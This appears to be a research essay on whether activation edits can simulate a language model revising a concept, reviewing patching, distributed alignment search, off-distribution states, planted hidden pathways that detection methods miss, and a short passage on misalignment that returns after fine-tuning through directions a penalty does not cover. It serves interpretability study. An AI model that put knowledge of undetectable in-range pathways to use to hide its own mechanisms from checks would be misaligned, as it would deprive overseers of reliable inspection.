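Most language models get their immediate goal from the prompt. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the task the model is about to do. When they took this output from a run in Python and added it to a run in C++, the model carried out the Python run's task in C++ up to 96% of the time. The figure was about 87% when they took the output from the indentation at the start of the line, a few tokens before the code for the task. These rates are somewhat generous because the judge, another language model, credited partial implementations.

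Here the goal stays the same while the way the model has to carry it out changes, which is closer to concept revision than a swap between two goals. But a palindrome is the same thing in both programming languages, so the model can write different code without revising its concept of a palindrome.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that the model keeps to its task by repeatedly reading the instructions, comparing them with the code so far, and working out what remains. A transformer can pass a state to a later token only through an attention layer, so it would run out of layers if it passed a goal along one token at a time. To test the proposal, they let a larger set of 250 heads read the task list from a different prompt, while all the other heads read the original one. The model carried out the task from the other prompt about 94% of the time.

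They also changed what the heads attended to by copying in the heads' queries from a run in which the model had already finished an additional task. If the queries track progress, the model should now skip that task. It did so about 57% of the time, compared with about 3% when they used the same number of random heads.

Editing an agent's internal state does not always change its choices as intended, even when that state is easy to read. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a nonlinear probe predicted how strongly an agent favoured its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But copying parts of that state from a run with a different preferred action did not reliably redirect the agent. Skipping an attention or MLP block changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, though not towards any chosen alternative. The paper cautions that these edits covered only some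 layers and directions, and that no steering direction was known to work on this model. The failure therefore doesn't show that the state has no effect on the action.

### The missing experiment

Searches of research preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that edits a concept in a model's goal to imitate an ontological crisis and then measures whether the model's choices follow what the concept was meant to refer to. Someone may have reported one elsewhere. The work on goals and choices suggests several reasons such an experiment would be difficult.

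A language model's goal is usually stated in its prompt. If an experimenter edits the concept of diamond only where the model processes each stone, the model's attention heads can still read the unedited word in the instructions. If the experimenter edits the word in the instructions as well, the model has in effect received new instructions. Both experiments would be worth running. Leaving the instructions unedited resembles the situation of de Blanc's agent, which has a new model of the world but a goal defined in terms of the old one. Editing both shows how the model acts once its goal also uses the new concept.

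A successful revision would also look much like a failed edit, because in both cases the model should mostly go on keeping the same stones. A successful concept swap is easier to recognize because the choice should change. To test a revision, the experimenter therefore needs a second choice that should change, such as how to clean the invented mineral once the model learns that water destroys one kind of it. Swapping the mineral for a different one at the same site would show whether edits there can change the model's choices at all.

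A model's choices depend on more than its prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in simple worlds with keys and doors. The agent always collected the key and reached its goal when the key was necessary. It also picked up useless keys in 17% of trajectories, and in 67.3% when one of two paths contained the key. The paper conjectures that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A model might keep a "Herkimer diamond" for a similar reason, so the experimenter has to measure how often it does so without any edit.

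Using a system that has its goal in its weights, such as the maze network or a reward model, can avoid the problem of the prompt. An experimenter could keep a reward model's vector $w$ fixed and revise only the states that it scores. Suppose $w = (1, 0)$, a plan to preserve diamonds has the state $(3, 0)$, and a plan to preserve quartz has the state $(2, 0)$. The diamond plan wins by 3 to 2. If a revised concept of diamond changes the first state to $(1, 2)$, the diamond plan scores 1 and the quartz plan wins, although the stones and the goal vector have not changed.

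## Whether an imposed edit can stand in for a real revision

If an edit to the concept of diamond makes a reward model prefer the quartz plan, it is tempting to conclude that the model would also prefer quartz after revising the concept itself. Every experiment that uses an edit to simulate concept revision depends on this inference. It has four premises:

1. The edit changes the intended concept and little else.
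2. The edited state is one that the model could have reached without the edit.
3. The rest of the model responds to that state as it would to the model's own revision.
4. An effect within one run predicts the effect of learning.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. For example, an edit might change only the concept of diamond but leave the model in a state that no text would produce.

### Changing the intended concept and little else

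An edit often affects concepts that correlate with its target. For example, erasing the concept of chest tubes also affected the concept of collapsed lungs. An edit can also produce the expected behaviour without changing the representation that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a very small network. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the number to the output. The first coordinate doesn't affect the output, and the second would if it weren't always zero.

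Let the recipient run have $x = 1$ and the donor run $x = 5$, so the states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Copying the third coordinate gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, which matches the donor run. Now patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which excludes the third coordinate. The donor state minus the recipient state is $(4, 0, 4)$, and its component along this direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. The patched state is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, although the third coordinate is still 1. The patch added half of the difference in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output, to the second, which is normally inactive and which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

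They found something similar in GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence saying that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it should answer "Mary". It uses the order in which the names first appeared. They ran distributed alignment search to find a direction for this order at layer 8, once in the hidden activations of an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task, and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, on average. A figure above 100% means that the preference reversed.

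| What the researchers patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP state slightly strengthens the right answer. MLPs give a search plenty of room to find such directions. This one compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so the next matrix ignores at least three-quarters of the dimensions. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction there, with an even stronger effect. (No part of the residual stream is irrelevant to every later layer, so in that column they removed the part that three attention heads important to the task ignore.)

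Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that in the small network, even the third coordinate fails the test of removing the ignored part. After the removal, that direction moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

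This is a fair objection to the test, though little can be concluded from the small network. In that network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. If the experimenter rescales what remains of each direction to unit length before patching, both keep their full effect.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The percentages in the table can be large even when the model's probabilities barely change. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component that consistently shifts the preference halfway is significant.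 Three such components would change the answer.

The two teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual-stream direction gave the intended answer 70% of the time, and the MLP direction did so 4% of the time. The teams disagree about whether the MLP result is a false discovery or no discovery at all. Either way, an experimenter who wants to edit the concept of diamond should prefer the residual stream and check that patching the whole state at that site has a similar effect.

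Makelov and colleagues also searched for directions that would change a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues warn that such a search may find a direction that only makes the model return the donor's answer. For the diamond test, the experimenter should fit the direction on many stones and test it on others.

A search can also be too flexible. Distributed alignment search rotates the activations before exchanging part of them, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, does not require a rotation. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changes to the network's states have the same effects as corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables, so a researcher could use any reversible function to map the states to the variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and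 colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on this function, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, the function can work like a lookup table that gives each activation whatever label the algorithm requires.

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" reports matching untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". Swapping activations between inputs then produced the answer the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. The smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task, could also be matched to the algorithm.

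The obvious reply is to allow only linear functions. This might miss variables that a model represents non-linearly, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this in a pretrained large language model, so the restriction seems to lose little for now. As a control, researchers can also run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search "finds" the concept of diamond there, its success in the real model is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Even a perfect match does not tell the researcher where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

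### States that the model could have reached

Patching can combine two natural states into one that the model never produces. Suppose a concept's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from $(0, 0)$. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside that region, at a distance of about 1.41. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching enough pairs coordinate by coordinate will produce such a state unless the natural region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common methods and found that all of them produced off-distribution states: adding the difference between two averages, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search.

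Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence from pernicious divergence. A change $v$ to a representation $h$ is harmless to the next computation if it doesn't affect the result of applying the weights $W$, so that $W(h + v) = Wh$. It can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number and the edit changes only its size. But the same change may matter for a different claim, such as one about what happens inside a layer whose overall output stays the same.

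Pernicious divergence produces its effect through something that is inactive in natural runs. In one of their examples, a network sorts states into classes A and B. Natural A states are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$; natural B states are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The network has three hidden units and chooses A if any of them is active. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

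which is zero for all four natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the third unit is now 0.5. The network chooses A, as the experimenter intended, but only because of a unit that never responds to a real A.

Moving the edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. No unit is active there, and the network no longer chooses A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original effect. Because this point is the exact average of the two A states, the result also shows that the network may not classify an average of A states as A.

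An edit may also have no unusual effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to their example. After the edit, the network chooses C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas without the edit the signal would have to be at least 1. An edited model could therefore pass the diamond test in a museum catalogue but behave strangely in a mining report. Experimenters can't test every context, but they can at least test several.

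To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of the search:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the edited state, and $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average of natural states that have the values the edit should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on this term reduced the divergence without making the search less accurate. In a small artificial task, a version of the term cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions worked better on classes that the search had not seen. However, the term also reduces harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that it can't guarantee that hidden pathways are removed.

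Computing $h_{\text{CL}}$ for a revised concept requires natural states that already contain that concept, and a model that has never encountered isotopes has none. A real discovery would also produce states unlike the model's earlier ones, so a state could differ from those produced by ordinary text and still be one the model could have reached. A better comparison is with the same model's states after it reads about the discovery in a variety of wordings.

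### Planted pathways and the limits of detection

Researchers usually don't know which successful edits to a real model worked through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases where they did know, by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest version, a new unit becomes active only above a threshold that no test prompt reaches, so the models behave as before, but an intervention might still activate it. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and repeated about 1.4 million interventions to see whether each one's success had depended on them.

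The main tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "the king from Paris" and to choose "is" or "are" after a noun. Liu and Chen tested several ways to detect successes that depended on a planted pathway. One measures how far the edited state is from the nearest natural state. Another records the range of each MLP neuron in later layers during ordinary runs with the same answer, repeats the edited run with every neuron held within its range, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears.

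The table gives the AUC of these methods on the pronoun task, where 0.5 is chance. In the visible pathways, 64 existing neurons can leave their natural ranges. In the in-range pathways, each of 128 neurons stays within its natural range, and only their combination is unusual. The last column shows a method that first moves the later activations close to similar natural ones, then restricts their ranges.

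| Model | Distance, visible | Restricted ranges, visible | Distance, in-range | Restricted ranges, in-range | Nearby natural activations, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Distance from natural states is a misleading measure for identifying genuine successes, because successes through a planted pathway tend to be closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Restricting the ranges of later neurons works well when individual neurons behave unusually, but no method is reliable when only their combination is unusual.

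This is a problem for simple filters such as the one in *reward-lens*, which labels a patch pernicious if the state is far from natural ones and the effect on the score is large. It measures how far with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between coordinates. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUC of that distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway. A large effect is also a poor warning sign, since a successful edit to an important concept should have one.

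Optimization makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that single neurons could reveal, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, GPT-2's own signal was strong enough that the search mostly used it, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share was still 47–76%. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual later activations cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on the larger models.

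Results from models without planted pathways are somewhat reassuring. In all four models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on later neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When the search had to avoid the most obvious directions, 49 of its 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these 49 successes "candidates" because nobody knows how the model would have reached those answers naturally.

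They applied this check to the models with planted pathways to find out how much it could miss. It caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible, but at most 2.6% when they were in-range. So ordinary patches on simple grammatical choices probably don't rely on neurons in extreme states. It is much less certain that they avoid unusual combinations, or that the same would hold for a concept like diamond in a larger model.

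### How the rest of the model responds

Even if an edited state is natural, the later layers might not treat it as the result of learning something. One reason is self-repair, in which other components take over after an experimenter removes one. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others that found backup components, which are normally inactive but respond when another component fails. GPT-2 has attention heads like this for the task with Mary and John.

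Suppose a concept normally adds 3 to the score for keeping a stone. When the experimenter erases it, a backup component adds 2, so the score falls by only 1 and the concept seems to matter a third as much as it does. A model that had lost the concept through learning might not trigger the backup, or might have lost the backup too.

The experimenter can measure this compensation by erasing the concept twice, once letting the later components respond freely and once holding them at their values from the unedited run. In the example, the score falls by 1 in the first run and by 3 in the second, so compensation offsets 2 points of the drop. Neither figure is simply the right one, since holding components fixed also creates combinations of values that may never occur naturally. Liu and Chen's check has the same weakness, because restricting some neurons can cause later ones to compensate.

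The model may also detect the edit. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that he might inject a thought, added the vector for a concept to their activations in some trials, and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. If a model treats an altered concept of diamond as an intrusion, its later choices may be partly a reaction to being edited, which is not normally how a person reacts to learning about isotopes.

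Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a model can sometimes mistake an injected concept for its own. He put an unrelated word at the start of the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it.

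Neither result is a reason to abandon edits, but an experimenter should ask both the edited model and an unedited one whether anything seems odd. It would also help to ask the model for the source of its new claims about diamonds. It could cite the laboratory report after a real revision, but after an edit it can only invent a source or say that it has none.

The hardest problem is that other beliefs may still presuppose the old concept. After an edit, a model might accept that carbon atoms differ in weight but still calculate the mass of every diamond as though they didn't. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which changing one fact in a model often failed to change others that follow from it. Similarly, the model that identified a Spanish passage as French but continued it in Spanish shows that a concept can change while the habits around it stay the same.

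An edited model doesn't need to be perfectly consistent, since people don't update all their beliefs at once either. Chemists who accepted isotopes presumably took a while to notice every calculation that the discovery affected. The experimenter should instead check whether the edited model's inconsistencies resemble those of the same model after it reads about the discovery. If the model that has read about it corrects the mass of a diamond and the edited model doesn't, the edit has left out part of the revision.

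### From one run to learning

Most edits last only for the run in which they are applied, unlike a learned revision. This difference matters less for an agent that works for weeks from its own notes, since it may revise a concept in its context without any change to its weights. Another agent might revise a concept only when its developers train it on new data. An experimenter should decide which kind of revision the edit is supposed to imitate.

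Some evidence suggests that the way a change is made affects the result. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of internal edit with plain prompting as ways to make four small models bring particular topics into their answers. It used 210 open-ended prompts, such as one about hopes for the next ten years. The edits often made the text less coherent and did worse overall than prompting. The models are old now, and the study tested control of a topic, not revision of a concept. But if two ways of introducing the same topic have such different side effects, an edit and a learned revision could easily differ too.

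Fine-tuning results are mixed on whether an imposed edit can stand in for a real revision. Nadaf's work on misaligned answers supports the idea, because the same subspace produced those answers when he added it in a single run and prevented them when he removed it throughout training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence against it: misalignment later returned through directions that their penalty did not cover. An edit shows what a model does with its current weights, but training can change which directions the model uses.

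Making an edit permanent does not turn it into learning, because an edited weight can create a route to a new answer instead of revising the old one. Rank-one editing, for instance, makes a small change to one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about some fact. Makelov and colleagues found that a closely related edit along a single direction in the activations could often imitate these changes in GPT-2 XL. When they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, almost none of the effect remained. They think this explains why such edits work even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact.

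A direct comparison would use four copies of the same model:

- one with no change;
- one with the edit;
- one that has read about the discovery in its prompt;
- one that has trained on documents about the discovery.

All four would answer the same questions about which stones to keep, how to clean them, what follows from the discovery, and unrelated matters. The experimenter should compare individual answers as well as totals. Suppose the edit and the training each change 20 choices out of 100. If 18 of those choices are the same, the edit predicts the effect of training well. If only 4 are the same, the overlap is no more than expected by chance, and the matching totals are a coincidence.

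To help explain a mismatch, the experimenter could also patch the state of the word "diamond" from the trained copy into the unchanged one. If the unchanged copy then makes the same choices as the trained copy, the important part of learning happened at or before that site, and a better edit there might reproduce it. If it doesn't, the training probably changed how later layers use the state, which no edit at that site can reproduce.

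Reading and training may give different results. Lepori and colleagues found that models can form a new arrangement of words in context and then fail to use it for another task, and training might overcome this. If so, an edit could be a good stand-in for one kind of real revision but not the other.

### What an edit can show without resembling learning

An edit can be informative without resembling learning. Suppose someone claims that a model keeps natural diamonds only because it represents them as diamonds. If an experimenter erases that representation at every layer and the model still keeps exactly the same stones, that is strong evidence against the claim, even though no agent would ever lose a concept this way.

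An imposed edit is a better stand-in for a real revision when it leaves behaviour intact than when it disrupts it. An off-distribution state can easily disrupt a model's choices for reasons unrelated to the edited concept, but it is unlikely to preserve a detailed pattern of choices by accident. The main exception is self-repair, where a backup component might recover the concept from the prompt. The experimenter therefore also has to check that the concept has not returned in a form that the eraser can't detect.

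An edit that does change behaviour supports a different claim, that the later layers can produce the new behaviour. Liu and Chen accept that unnatural computation may not matter when the claim is only that an edit is sufficient to control behaviour. That claim might be enough for someone worried about tampering. The table gives the most an experimenter can usually conclude if one premise fails and the other three hold, along with the controls that best address the failure.

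| Premise that fails | What the experimenter can still conclude | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes only the intended concept | Some edit at this site can produce the behaviour | Patch the whole state; measure related concepts; repeat the search on random weights |
| The model could have reached the state | The later layers are capable of the behaviour | Compare with states from runs that describe the discovery; restrict later neurons to their natural ranges |
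| The rest of the model responds as it would to its own revision | The concept contributes to the behaviour when other components don't compensate | Hold later components fixed; ask whether anything seems odd; test what follows from the discovery |
| One run predicts learning | The model, with its present weights, uses the concept in this way | Give the same questions to copies that have read about the discovery or trained on it |

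Every row also needs a matched control. The direction for an unrelated concept, applied at a strength that changes the later activations by about the same amount, is a stricter control than a random direction. For patching, the experimenter can also copy the state of "diamond" between two runs in which it should mean the same thing. Any change in the model's choices then comes from the patching itself.

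Finally, edits can put limits on what a revision could do. These limits are easy to calculate for a reward model because its score is $w \cdot h + b$. If a revision moves the final state $h$ by at most $d$, the score can change by at most $d\,\|w\|$. Let $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and suppose that the plan to preserve diamonds scores 3 points higher than the quartz plan. A revision that moves only the diamond plan's state, by no more than 0.5, can lower its score by at most 2.5, so the diamond plan still scores higher, whatever the revision is about.

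No such formula is available for a choice that depends on many later layers. The experimenter could instead search for the most damaging edit of a given size at one site. The edits the search could try include every revision of that size that acts only through that site, along with many that no model would ever make. If even the worst edit it finds leaves the diamonds in the collection, a real revision of that size at that site should too. This would be evidence but not proof, because the search might have missed a worse edit, and a real revision might also affect the choice through other sites.
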